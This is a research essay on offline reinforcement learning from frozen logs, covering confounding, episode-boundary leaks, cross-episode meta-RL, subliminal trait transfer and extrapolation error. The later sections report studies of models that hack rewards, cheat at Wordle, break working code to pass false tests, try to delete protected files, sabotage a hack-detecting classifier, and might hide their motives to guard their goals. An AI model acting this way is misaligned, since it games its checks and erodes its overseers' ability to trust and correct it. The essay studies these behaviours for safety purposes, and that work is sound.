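In the 90/10 log, 90% of the cooperative moves came from the more cooperative policy, which had also cooperated on the previous move 90% of the time. The other 10% came from the less cooperative policy, which had cooperated on the previous move 10% of the time. So $q = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, and by the same reasoning $r = 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$. For two policies that cooperate with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the difference $q - r$ is $(2p-1)^2$, which rises above 1/2 when $p$ reaches about 0.85.

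With any number of such policies, $q - r$ is the share of the variance in moves that comes from differences between the policies rather than from randomness within each one. The learner cooperates when this share is more than half. A single policy that tends to repeat its last move can have the same effect. If it repeats with probability $s$ and otherwise switches, $q - r$ is $2s - 1$, so the learner cooperates when $s$ is above 3/4.

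The learner had no influence on these logs, and the good rewards that accompanied cooperative moves came from earlier cooperation by the same policy, not from the moves themselves. A news site could have this problem if it pooled logs from two regional editions. Suppose one edition has promoted inflammatory articles for years and its remaining readers click on them reliably, while the other has a mixed readership that clicks less. Inflammatory articles do better in the pooled log. A learner that can't see which audience it is serving may promote them everywhere and drive moderate readers away from the second edition too.

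In this respect a frozen log can be worse than live data. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners whose rewards depend on their policy as well as their action. It considers value-based learners, such as Q-learners, that end up always taking the action they rate highest. If such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates are accurate for that policy, every action the policy takes must be the best one available while the policy is in force. In the prisoner's dilemma, only constant defection meets this condition. A live Q-learner that settled on cooperation would start to gather data from one steady policy, which would show that defecting earns 1/2 more. In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, the Q-learners that mostly cooperated never settled, but kept switching back and forth. A learner trained on the 90/10 log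 can settle on cooperation permanently because it never gathers the data that would correct its estimates.

Splitting the 90/10 log by policy makes defecting the higher-valued action again. In the more cooperative policy's data, defecting is worth 0.4 and cooperating −0.1. In the other policy's data, the values are −0.4 and −0.9. Defecting is better by 1/2 within each policy's data but worse in the combined log, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Recording the previous move also restores the preference for defecting, because defecting then earns 1/2 more after either kind of move. This fix is better for a single policy that repeats itself, since its log can't be split by policy.

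Neither repair works on the 100/0 log, which contains no defection after cooperation and no cooperation after defection. Engineers can avoid this problem when they gather the data by picking one of the two policies at random for every move. Each move is then equally likely to be cooperation or defection, whatever the previous move was, so the log contains all four combinations of previous and current moves. Krueger and colleagues similarly rotated learners among copies of the environment, and none of their Q-learners then ended up mostly cooperating.

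### What research on confounding adds

Researchers call the general problem *confounding*. *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (2022) defines a confounded dataset as one in which an unrecorded state affects both the actions and their outcomes. Medicine has many examples, because doctors respond to things they don't write down. Krueger and colleagues mention a model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma. These patients had done better because they had received more aggressive care, so a hospital that used the prediction to treat them less aggressively would have endangered them.

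More data of the same kind do not solve the problem. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) shows that two different environments can produce identical logs if the policies that gathered the data compensated for the difference. For example, without the previous move, the 100/0 log looks exactly like a log from a game in which cooperating always gives a reward of 0 and defecting always gives −1/2. A myopic learner should cooperate in that game. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) states more generally that observed data alone usually do not determine an action's causal effect, so the learner needs further assumptions or extra information.

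According to *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, the most common assumption is that the hidden factor is "memoryless", meaning roughly that it arises afresh at each step. A hidden previous move violates this assumption, because each action sets the hidden factor for the next step. The assumption also fails whenever a policy influences later episodes through something the log leaves out, such as the mix of readers or the files on a phone. Guarantees that rely on this assumption therefore don't cover the cases that matter most here.

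The most reliable fix is to record whatever carries over between episodes. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) treats ordinary offline learning as the special case of its problem with no unobserved state. When engineers can't recover the missing information, *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) offers a partial remedy. It estimates how much uncertainty hidden confounding adds to each value and trains policies to avoid actions whose apparent advantage might come from confounding. This improved performance on synthetic and medical data, but it can't determine whether cooperation actually increases reward. The paper also describes hidden confounding as widely overlooked in offline reinforcement learning.

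### Value estimates that cross an episode boundary

Recording the previous move protects a myopic learner, but it can expose a far-sighted one. Q-learning estimates an action's value partly from its own estimate for the next state, which is called *bootstrapping*. At the end of an episode there should be no next state to count. A training program therefore needs a switch, $b$, in the target toward which it moves each estimate:

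$$\text{target} = \text{reward} + \gamma\, b \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

The switch $b$ is 0 at the end of an episode and 1 everywhere else. If the log joins episodes without marking where they end, $b$ stays at 1, and the current episode's value estimates include the value of the next episode's starting state.

In the prisoner's dilemma, every move is its own episode. With $b = 0$ throughout, the learner compares immediate rewards and defects. With $b = 1$, the target also counts the bonus that cooperating brings on the next move, so the learner cooperates for any discount factor above 1/2, as it does when designers score each move by its discounted return. The policy that gathered the log need not have cooperated often, because Q-learning can compute the value of constant cooperation from single steps as long as the log contains all four combinations of previous and present moves.

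If the log leaves out the previous move, the learner sees the same next state whichever action it takes. Bootstrapping then adds the same amount to the value of each action and does not favor cooperation. A method that sums the rewards that actually followed each action would still detect the later benefit of cooperating.

Engineers sometimes deliberately let value estimates cross an episode boundary. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish tasks that end at a time limit from tasks that would continue indefinitely but are cut short to give the learner more varied experience. They recommend stopping the target at the limit in the first kind and bootstrapping past it in the second. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an agent that bootstrapped past the limit trained in episodes of only 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million.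 An agent that was trained to maximize its reward within the limit, and could see how much time remained, threw itself forward at the last moment. This gained it some distance, and falling over afterward didn't reduce the reward it was trained to maximize.

Pardo and colleagues also ran a small test on a grid with a prize of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite corner. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and episodes ended after three steps. The training data came from random actions, so the behavior policy was effectively frozen. An agent that could see the remaining time stayed put when it didn't have time to reach a prize. An agent that bootstrapped past the limit headed for the larger prize no matter how little time was left, so it took penalties for moves that would be rewarded only after the episode ended.

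A third agent stopped its targets at the time limit but could not see how much time remained. It always set off for the nearer prize, even when it could not get there. Its value estimate for each square combined visits from early and late in an episode, so the prize's value spread to squares from which the agent could not reach it. In episodes of more than one step, the learner may therefore need to know how much time is left, even when the boundary is marked correctly. Methods that use complete returns, such as REINFORCE, avoid this particular leak.

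*Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant gains from bootstrapping past time limits in simulated walking and running tasks, and notes that researchers often overlook this setting or leave it undocumented. Bootstrapping past the limit is a sensible default for a robot that should keep walking. But if engineers copied it into a recommender whose sessions end after a fixed time, each session's value would include an estimate of later rewards, including any benefit from having changed the user.

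### Training sequences that span several episodes

A model can also learn cross-episode behavior without estimating any values. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained ordinary reinforcement learners separately on many tasks and saved their complete histories, from the first clumsy attempts to the last skilled ones. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict each action from the history before it. The training minimizes

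$$-\sum_t \log P_\theta(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the present observation and $h_{t-1}$ contains earlier observations, actions and rewards, including those from previous episodes.

The training is offline because the transformer never acts during it. The transformer isn't trained to maximize reward, and past rewards appear only in its input. But the actions in a history improve as the original learner improves, so to predict them well, the transformer has to produce slightly better behavior than its input shows. It can then improve at a new task from one episode to the next, with its parameters fixed, by using the record of its own earlier episodes as input, which is called *in-context* learning.

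In one test, the transformer had to find an invisible goal in a dark room, knowing only its own position. It explored, then used what it had found in earlier episodes to return to the goal. A harder version with a hidden key and door had 6,561 possible tasks. The transformer had trained on fewer than 2,000 of them but performed almost optimally when tested on mostly new ones. A comparison model that trained only on expert play failed to explore in most settings. Laskin and colleagues also compared their method with RL², which trains online to maximize reward over several episodes. The offline transformer matched RL² in the dark rooms and came within 13% of it in a three-dimensional maze.

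The transformer needed to read two to four episodes at a time to learn near-optimal behavior, though it began to show improvement when it could read about one. *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025) likewise treats training segments that span several episodes as crucial. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, calls the distribution of histories the critical design variable. In the dark rooms, the transformer learned exploration from the histories, as Laskin and colleagues intended. A transformer trained on histories of recommenders that became more accurate by driving away unpredictable readers might learn to do the same, although these experiments did not test anything like that.

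More recent work on language models rewards cross-episode behavior directly, but it does so online, with the model generating its own training episodes. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, give a model up to three attempts at the same task and have it write a reflection after each failure. The return for an action in attempt $n$ is

$$G^{(n)} = g^{(n)} + \sum_{m>n} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g^{(m)},$$

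where $g^{(n)}$ is the return from that action to the end of its own attempt, $g^{(m)}$ is the full return of a later attempt, and $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is a separate discount factor between attempts, which they usually set to 0.6. They compared this method with the best of their single-episode methods. The figures are the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt and within three attempts.

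| Task | Single-episode training, first attempt | Single-episode training, three attempts | Cross-episode training, first attempt | Cross-episode training, three attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

In Minesweeper and Webshop, where the model has to discover hidden information, cross-episode training lowered success on the first attempt but raised it by the third attempt. In Sokoban, where the whole board is visible, it did not lower first-attempt success. This is consistent with the model giving up some early success to learn about the task.

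Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, use a simpler reward, the number of successes in three episodes. They tested an 8-billion-parameter model on two kinds of puzzle it had not seen in training. By the third episode, it solved 55% of mazes and 59% of Mastermind puzzles, compared with 45% and 21% for a model trained on single episodes. Larger models improved most in the third episode and only modestly in the first, where the largest sometimes did worse.

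Jiang and colleagues chose online training because they believed offline data limit a model to imitation. But freezing the behavior policy would not remove the incentive their return creates. If a log contained three-attempt trials and training scored them with the same formula, actions in the first attempt would still get credit for success in the third. Training would then optimize over the whole trial, even if the designers called each attempt an episode.

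Setting $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ to 0 would let the model read its earlier attempts without rewarding it for preparing later ones. The reflections would need the same change, because they receive the next attempt's reward. A stricter fix is to cut every training sequence at the episode boundary and also clear the model's context at that boundary during deployment. The model would then lose the ability to learn from its own attempts, the ability these methods are meant to provide. Clearing the context also wouldn't remove notes or files that an agent has saved elsewhere.

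### Choosing among policies by live results

Even if the log and the training targets are sound, engineers still have to choose which policy to use. They usually train several with different *hyperparameters* (settings such as the learning rate) and save *checkpoints* (copies of a policy at different stages of training). If they test these live and keep the best, they add an outer loop of selection, as population-based training does.

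Suppose engineers run live tests of constant cooperation and constant defection in the prisoner's dilemma, each over $n$ moves from the same starting state. Let $B$ be the bonus that each policy inherits on its first move, either 0 or 1. The cooperator earns $B - 1$ and the defector earns $B - n/2$, so they tie when $n$ is 2 and the cooperator wins any longer trial. On a log from a coin-tossing policy, the defector wins by 1/2 per move, so live tests longer than two moves reverse the ranking. Live testing can also undo a deliberate choice of discount factor. If engineers train policies with several values of $\gamma$ on a log that records the state and joins episodes, the policies with values above 1/2 will do better in live tests because they cooperate.

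Live selection is common in research described as offline. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) pointed out that existing methods chose hyperparameters by running every candidate in the environment, which broke the offline assumption. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) found that the number of policies researchers try live can change which algorithm looks best. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (2025) still found extensive, undocumented online tuning. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which applies offline learning to bus control, also describes the practice as common.

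Most of this research uses simulators that reset after each episode, so a policy can't benefit from what it did in an earlier one. In a real service, the effects of a policy's actions on users can last into later episodes. Jackson and colleagues distinguish several settings, including one in which engineers train a set of policies offline, deploy one, and then use online performance to decide which to use. With real users, a policy could be chosen because its earlier actions had changed its audience in ways that improved its later performance.

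A single round of selection has a fairly weak influence. Choosing one of 20 candidates conveys at most $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3, bits of information, and selection can favor cross-episode behavior only if a candidate already has it. Repeated rounds could have a stronger effect, as frequent selection did in population-based training.

Engineers can avoid live selection by ranking the candidates on logged data. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that this can work reliably if they carefully choose the learning algorithm and the method of estimating values. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found more mixed results, with a strong and statistically significant correlation between its offline score and true performance in 18 of 28 tuning tasks. According to the same paper, fitted Q-evaluation, a popular evaluation method, has hyperparameters that themselves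 need online tuning. Offline ranking also inherits any confounding in the log, so it would rank the cooperator first on the 90/10 log without the previous move.

Another option is to test the candidates live, drawing one at random for each visit. All of them then face the same audience, so a policy that drives away unpredictable readers improves its rivals' results as well as its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, an even random mix gives the constant cooperator an average of −1/2 and the constant defector an average of 0. Assigning each user to one candidate for the whole test would weaken this protection, because a candidate could then benefit from changing its own users' tastes. Shifting traffic toward the current leader and comparing averages over the whole test would also weaken it. Each candidate would collect most of its results in periods when it had usually handled the previous visit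 too, as the policies in the 90/10 log did. Comparing candidates only within periods when their shares of traffic stayed constant avoids this.

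## Can a policy trained on frozen data still influence people and later episodes once deployed?

Once deployed, a policy trained on frozen data chooses its own actions, and people respond to them. Whether it tries to influence those people depends partly on what it learned from its data and objective, and partly on what happens during use. A language model, for example, can adapt to feedback in its context while its parameters stay fixed.

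### Learning to influence people from recordings

An agent can learn to influence people without interacting with anyone during training, as Hong, Levine and Dragan showed in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They used a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a game in which two players sharing a kitchen put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. At each step a player can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

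For the first experiment, Hong and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing 25 games of 1,200 steps each. In 20 games, both people played normally. In the other five, one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients onto counters. The partner did not know this and could not predict what that player would do, so the pair coordinated badly.

Hong and colleagues then changed the goal. In one kitchen, a soup now counted double if the agent's human partner delivered it. In another, a soup counted double if it contained only tomatoes. Nobody in the recordings had played for these rewards, so the researchers recalculated the logged rewards to match the new goals. They trained the agent with conservative Q-learning, a form of Q-learning that lowers the estimated value of actions that are unusual in the data.

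The agent learned to put a plate on the counter near its partner and then fetch ingredients for the next soup. In one game, the partner dropped the onion they were carrying, took the plate and served the soup. Hong and colleagues found no example of this maneuver in the recordings, but they found its parts. Some players had picked up a plate by mistake and put it down again, and some had noticed a plate nearby and used it.

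Bootstrapping joins such parts. Suppose one recording shows a player using a nearby plate to deliver a soup worth 2 points ten steps later. At the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, having a plate near the partner is worth about 1.8. In another recording, someone puts an unwanted plate down in a similar spot. Q-learning values an action by the state it leads to, so putting the plate down is also worth about 1.8, even though nobody in the log did it to get help.

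Ten people played with the trained agents in 30 games of 400 steps for each kitchen and training method. Offline reinforcement learning scored higher than imitating all the recordings or only the ten best. It also scored higher than a method that had practiced in a simulator with other artificial players, as that practice had not prepared it for partners who play badly.

The second experiment tested a more lasting kind of influence, in which the agent had to change its partner's *latent strategy*, the hidden plan or habit behind the partner's moves. Hong and colleagues recorded 20 more games in each of two new kitchens. One player knew that tomato-only soups counted double, while the other knew only that they lacked some information. This encouraged the informed player to try to redirect the other.

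From the last four states of the game, $h$, a neural network $f$ produces eight numbers, $z$, that stand for the partner's current strategy. A second network, $d$, tries to predict the partner's action $\tilde{a}$ from $z$. Training adjusts both to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log d(\tilde{a} \mid z)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(z \mid h)\,\|\,p_0(z)\big)\big].$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second discourages abrupt changes by penalizing the distance between the new estimate of the strategy and $p_0$, the estimate from the previous step. The agent then learns Q-values of the form $Q(s, a, z)$, so the value of an action can depend on what the partner seems to be trying to do and how the action might change that.

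The trained agent blocked its partner when the partner headed for the onions, and went back to its own work once the partner turned toward the tomatoes. It earned more reward than an agent trained with ordinary offline learning, and noticeably more than a version that saw the same history but had no separate model of the partner's strategy.

In both experiments, teams earned much more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. Some of that increase probably came from soups already under way, so a comparison with a scripted partner is better evidence of influence. When the partner always picked up onions regardless of what the agent did, all the methods in the second experiment earned about the same. The new method's advantage with people must therefore have come mostly from changing those people's behavior.

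This was a simple game with ten test players. The first experiment shows that offline learning can assemble a way of influencing people that nobody in the data used. The second shows that it can produce more lasting influence, but the players in those recordings had a reason to attempt it. Hong and colleagues left open whether one agent could do both.

The influence and its reward both fell within a single game, which is one episode. The same method could learn cross-episode influence if the log and the return both spanned several episodes with the same people. For example, a recommender trained on months of each reader's history, with a return covering all those months, could learn to change a reader's tastes this week to get more clicks next month. Even if engineers cut off the return at the end of each session, training would still reward influence that increases clicks within the session.

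These results also complicate Gilbert and colleagues' suggestion that auditors can judge the risk of reward hacking by examining the dataset. An auditor who searched the first set of kitchen recordings for successful influence would have found none. To see the risk, the auditor would have had to notice that the recordings contained the parts of successful influence and that the objective rewarded combining them.

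### Feedback loops with fixed parameters

A language model's behavior can change after release even if its parameters are frozen, because its output can change its surroundings and the resulting feedback becomes part of its next input. In 2024 Pan and colleagues described *in-context reward hacking*, in which a model uses this feedback to get better at its stated goal and causes harmful side effects in the process. Wan, Chen and colleagues recount in *LCO* (2026) that a GPT-4 agent that revised tweets to increase engagement also made them more toxic, and that a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to complete its task.

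Wan and colleagues ran the same kinds of test on four models. Without safeguards, toxicity rose during 55% to 85% of the tweet runs, depending on the model, and in-context reward hacking occurred in 22% to 33% of the tasks with simulated tools. Random fluctuation alone would make toxicity rise in about half the tweet runs, so GPT-3.5's 55% is much weaker evidence than GPT-4's 76% or Llama 3.1's 85%. In their remedy, the model lists possible harms before it starts, then generates and recombines several candidate actions, and a judge picks one that is both safe and effective. For GPT-4, this reduced the share of tweet runs with rising toxicity from 76% to 37% and the share of tool tasks with reward hacking from 22% to 7%. A simpler instruction to put safety first did better on toxicity for two of the four models.

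The loop does not need an outside audience. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studied a model that writes an essay, scores it and revises it based on its own criticism. The model's scores can drift from human ratings of the same essays even though the model and the raters use the same criteria.

In-context learning can also carry bad habits from one episode to the next. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play series of ten Wordle games, with a hidden copy of the solution that they could find if they looked. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 series. These three models often took several games to discover the cheat, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Two other models never cheated. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gives agents with frozen parameters feedback after each task, which may be only one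 bit indicating whether a database's final state was correct. The memory that lets such an agent improve could also let it repeat a trick that worked on an earlier customer.

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) limits both the learner's influence on its training data and its reward for later effects, but the trained model still has to handle feedback from its own actions when it is used. During training, a fixed reference model writes programs and revises them up to three times in response to test results. The learner receives these partial histories, writes only the next program, and is rewarded for that program alone. Its programs therefore never determine which history it sees next. In use, it revises its own programs for up to eight turns.

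Chen and colleagues tested how the models handled bad feedback by swapping the correct answers of two test cases, so that no correct program could pass both. Models often broke working programs to satisfy the false tests. The number of such errors rose from 229 to 855 for Qwen3 8B and from 61 to 196 for a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 after an initial round of fine-tuning followed by COBALT. The comparison does not separate the effects of the two stages, and changing a program to fit a false test is not the same as trying to influence later episodes. But the increase shows that a model can become worse at handling a feedback loop even when the data and reward in its final training stage leave out the later effects of its actions.

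The fixed histories also made the problem easier to correct, because Chen and colleagues could edit the test results in them without having the model generate anything new. Adding histories with false tests to the training data cut Qwen3's errors from 855 to 85 and the other model's from 196 to 119. Qwen3 then did slightly worse on a separate coding benchmark, perhaps because it now acted on feedback too rarely.

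### Traits that pass through the data

A frozen collector can also pass its traits to a model trained on its data, even when the data seem unrelated to those traits. This is called *subliminal learning*. In the best-known experiment, by Cloud and colleagues, a "teacher" model with a preference for a particular animal wrote sequences of numbers. The experimenters removed any explicit reference to the animal and trained a "student" model on the rest. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the student starts from the same base model as the teacher and never sees the instruction that gave the teacher its preference. When asked for its favorite animal after training, the student often names the teacher's.

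Cloud and colleagues explained this by the shared starting point. Let the base model have parameters $\theta_0$ and the teacher $\theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the direction of the change that gave the teacher its trait. If training changes the student's parameters by a small amount $\delta$, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

$$\|\delta\|^2 - 2\varepsilon\,\delta^\top\Delta.$$

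As *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out, a small enough update therefore brings the student closer whenever $\delta^\top\Delta$ is positive. A simple case shows why it usually would be. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about $\varepsilon J\Delta$. One step of gradient descent toward those outputs, with squared error and learning rate $\eta$, gives $\delta = \eta\varepsilon J^\top J\Delta$, so

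$$\delta^\top\Delta = \eta\varepsilon\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The training inputs can be about anything, as long as the change that gave the teacher the trait also slightly altered its outputs on them. A student with different starting parameters has a different $J$, so the argument no longer guarantees that imitation will move it toward the trait. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting points, which suggested that a shared base model might be necessary.

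Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that preferences could transfer between small models that differed in their starting parameters, training data, size or architecture, though the effect was usually much weaker than between models with the same base. In the Pythia family, students that shared the teacher's base model had a stronger preference for the teacher's favorite animal than every control student in 97% of runs. In those runs, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting parameters and had seen their training data in a different order, the figures were 19% of runs and 0.8 points, although a few of those runs showed large effects, up to 61 points.

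Tang and colleagues also found that part of the signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. When they replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same frequencies but no pattern in their order, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% remained in the OLMo family. The experiments mostly used small models and preferences for animals, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at modeling language.

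Filtering is an unreliable defense. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) reports that none of the data-level defenses in earlier tests reliably removed or detected such a bias, even when the defender knew what to look for. The paper's own method tries to identify the topic of the bias by comparing a dataset's text with clean text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.83 when the researchers knew which teacher model had produced the data and 0.46 when they did not.

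The strong transfer between models that share a base model is a problem for a frozen collector, because the obvious collector for a language model is an earlier copy of the same model. If that copy tends to flatter users or encourage them to rely on it, the learner might pick up the tendency from transcripts that contain no clear example of it. These experiments did not test that trait. They also trained students to imitate, whereas a learner that picks actions by their estimated value copies the collector less directly.

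Reward hacking can survive filtering in a more visible way. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with one wrong test case each. They told it to pass the tests even if it had to write special code for the wrong ones, and it did so 28% of the time. They then sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest solutions, and checked the remaining 146 examples partly by hand. They removed the instruction to pass the tests and trained the same model on those examples.

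After training, the model hacked significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind. When Azarbal and colleagues kept the instruction in the training data, hacking fell. The reasoning written alongside the honest solutions offers an explanation. Half of these passages mentioned the test cases, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. With the instruction removed, training taught the model to think about passing tests without being asked, and this outweighed the effect of the honest answers.

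Subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation, because the same data also made GPT-4o hack more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini hacked less after training on the data, but they had started with high rates, and every model still hacked more than it did after training with the instruction left in. Several readers of the post proposed training on the code without the reasoning to show how much the reasoning matters, and Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this test would be valuable. They had confirmed the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it.

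The deleted instruction resembles the missing previous move in a confounded log. It affected the collector's behavior, and without it the learner associates that behavior with the ordinary request. Engineers who use a frozen collector should keep its full instructions in the log and be wary of collecting data under instructions they would not want the trained policy to follow.

### Could isolated episodes protect the wrong motive?

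Some language models seem to learn to pursue reward itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents that gave them opposite beliefs about what their grader rewards, then measured how much their behavior differed. Over a training run of OpenAI's o3, checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number and a model answered 4, because stray text suggested that the grader would reward even numbers.

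A reward-seeking model might care only about reward in the current episode (an *on-episode* reward seeker) or also about reward in other episodes, including those of other copies of itself (a *beyond-episode* reward seeker). The difference matters for safety because a beyond-episode reward seeker has a reason to hide misbehavior, cooperate with its other copies and make later tasks easier, while an on-episode reward seeker gains nothing from protecting its future deployment.

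A model's motive to influence other episodes may come from something other than reinforcement learning. Language models' initial training text usually treats an AI system as one entity with one name, and companies then train a consistent character into all its copies. By the time a model starts to pursue reward, its concept of "itself" may already include every copy with the same parameters. As weak evidence for this, one model that researchers had deliberately trained to hack sabotaged a classifier meant to detect reward hacking, even though nobody would apply the classifier in that episode.

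Training can work against this motive if episodes interact. Suppose a model earns reward in a separate episode for confessing how it did an earlier task. A beyond-episode reward seeker might conceal a hack so that developers don't fix it, and would lose the reward for confessing. Or suppose several copies work on the same code and each earns reward for its own part. A copy that neglects its part to help the others earns less. In both cases, training pushes the model toward caring only about the current episode, or toward hiding its wider motive until training is over, which researchers call *goal-guarding*. If episodes never interact, the two motives lead to much the same actions and the same reward, so training does little to favor either. Isolating episodes to prevent cross-episode influence could therefore remove a pressure that would have corrected the motive to seek that influence.

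There are still several reasons to expect on-episode reward seekers. Thinking about other episodes takes effort that earns no reward in the current one. The two motives are so similar that a small change in parameters might turn one into the other. Beyond-episode reward is also so constantly tempting that a model may repeatedly reveal its motive before it learns to hide it. But a model that guards its goals is more likely to pass developers' tests, because it wants to be deployed. It already has to understand its overseers to earn reward, which makes hiding easier. Even an on-episode reward seeker could gradually come to seek beyond-episode reward after release, for example through notes that copies leave for one another. One tentative 2026 estimate, for near-future models that seek reward in one of these ways, gives 55% to on-episode reward seekers, 25% to beyond-episode seekers that guard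 their goals and 20% to beyond-episode seekers that don't.

The most direct test so far favors the on-episode view. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (2026), Anthropic trained a large model on 80 environments known to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model attempted unauthorized cyberattacks and tampered with its reward, but Anthropic found no evidence that it sought reward beyond the episode. If the training episodes were isolated, as they seem to be in most current training, this is some evidence that models do not start seeking reward beyond the episode as readily as the argument suggests. However, this is only one model, and a model that hid its goals well could have produced the same results.

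Isolating episodes is also different from freezing the data-collecting policy. A myopic learner trained on the log of a policy that acts at random still learns to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, so freezing the collector does not by itself remove the training pressure against sacrificing present reward for a later episode. That pressure disappears only if the log contains no such sacrifices, either because engineers reset everything between episodes or because the collector never tried them. Engineers could deliberately include them, using confession tasks or shared code for which each copy earns its own reward. This would train the learner not to make these sacrifices, but engineers still couldn't tell whether it had lost the motive to seek reward beyond the current episode or had only learned when not to act on it.

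## Why does a learner do worse on data it did not gather?

Freezing the data-collecting policy removes one way for the learner to correct its mistakes. A learner that gathers its own data can discover that it has overrated an action by trying it and getting less reward than it predicted. A learner that trains on another policy's data may never see the results of the action it rates highest. It can end up performing worse than the policy that gathered the data, even with millions of examples and even if it started as an exact copy of that policy.

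### Unfamiliar states and unfamiliar actions

*Distributional mismatch* is the difference between the states and actions in the data and those the trained policy would produce. Some mismatch is unavoidable, because a policy can only outperform the one that collected the data by acting differently. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) calls this mismatch the fundamental challenge of offline learning. A language model that trains on answers from a slightly older copy of itself has a milder form of this problem.

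Mismatch in states causes errors when the policy is used. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that imitates correct actions. In states like those in the log, it makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$. But one mistake can take it into a state that the log doesn't contain, where it may keep making mistakes until the episode ends. Over an episode of $H$ steps, the best possible upper bound on the number of mistakes grows with $H^2\epsilon$. If the learner can visit these new states during training and learn the correct actions there, the bound grows only with $H\epsilon$.

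Suppose a learner has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and an episode lasts 100 steps. On average, a learner that recovers immediately spends one step per episode in error, while a learner that never recovers spends about 37.

Mismatch in actions harms the learner earlier, during training. A Q-learner that trains on a log evaluates only states from the log, but to estimate their value it has to consider actions that the collector may never have taken in those states.

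### How a bad guess spreads

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named the resulting problem *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. It starts with Q-learning's target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$. The log supplies $r$ and $s'$, but the maximum covers every action available in $s'$, including those that do not appear in the log for that state. A neural network still estimates values for these actions by extrapolating from cases that look similar.

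Suppose ten actions in the next state never appear in the log, and each has a true value of 0. The network's estimate for each has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the ten averages about 1.54, because taking the maximum selects the action the network has overrated most.

Bootstrapping then passes the error on. The inflated target becomes the estimate for the previous action, which enters the target for the action before that. If a new error of 1.54 is added each time a value passes back one step, the total bias $B$ settles where

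$$B = 0.99\,(B + 1.54), \qquad \text{so} \qquad B = \frac{0.99 \times 1.54}{0.01} \approx 152.$$

The bias reaches about 15 after ten such steps and 97 after a hundred. If no reward exceeds 1, no true value can exceed 100 at this discount factor, so an estimate of 152 could not be correct.

This example assumes that the estimates for unseen actions rise with the estimates for seen actions. That can happen in a neural network, because the same parameters produce all the estimates. In a table with a separate entry for each action, the unseen entries would keep their initial values, and the bias in this example could not exceed the largest of those values. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a tabular Q-learner effectively solves an altered environment, in which every unseen action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial estimate.

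An online learner makes the same kind of error but can recover from it. If it overrates an unfamiliar action, it tries the action, observes the real reward and lowers its estimate. The error can even be useful, because it makes the learner explore. With a fixed log, the learner never tries the action, so nothing brings the estimate down. (In problems where the learner minimizes cost instead of maximizing reward, the harmful errors are underestimates.)

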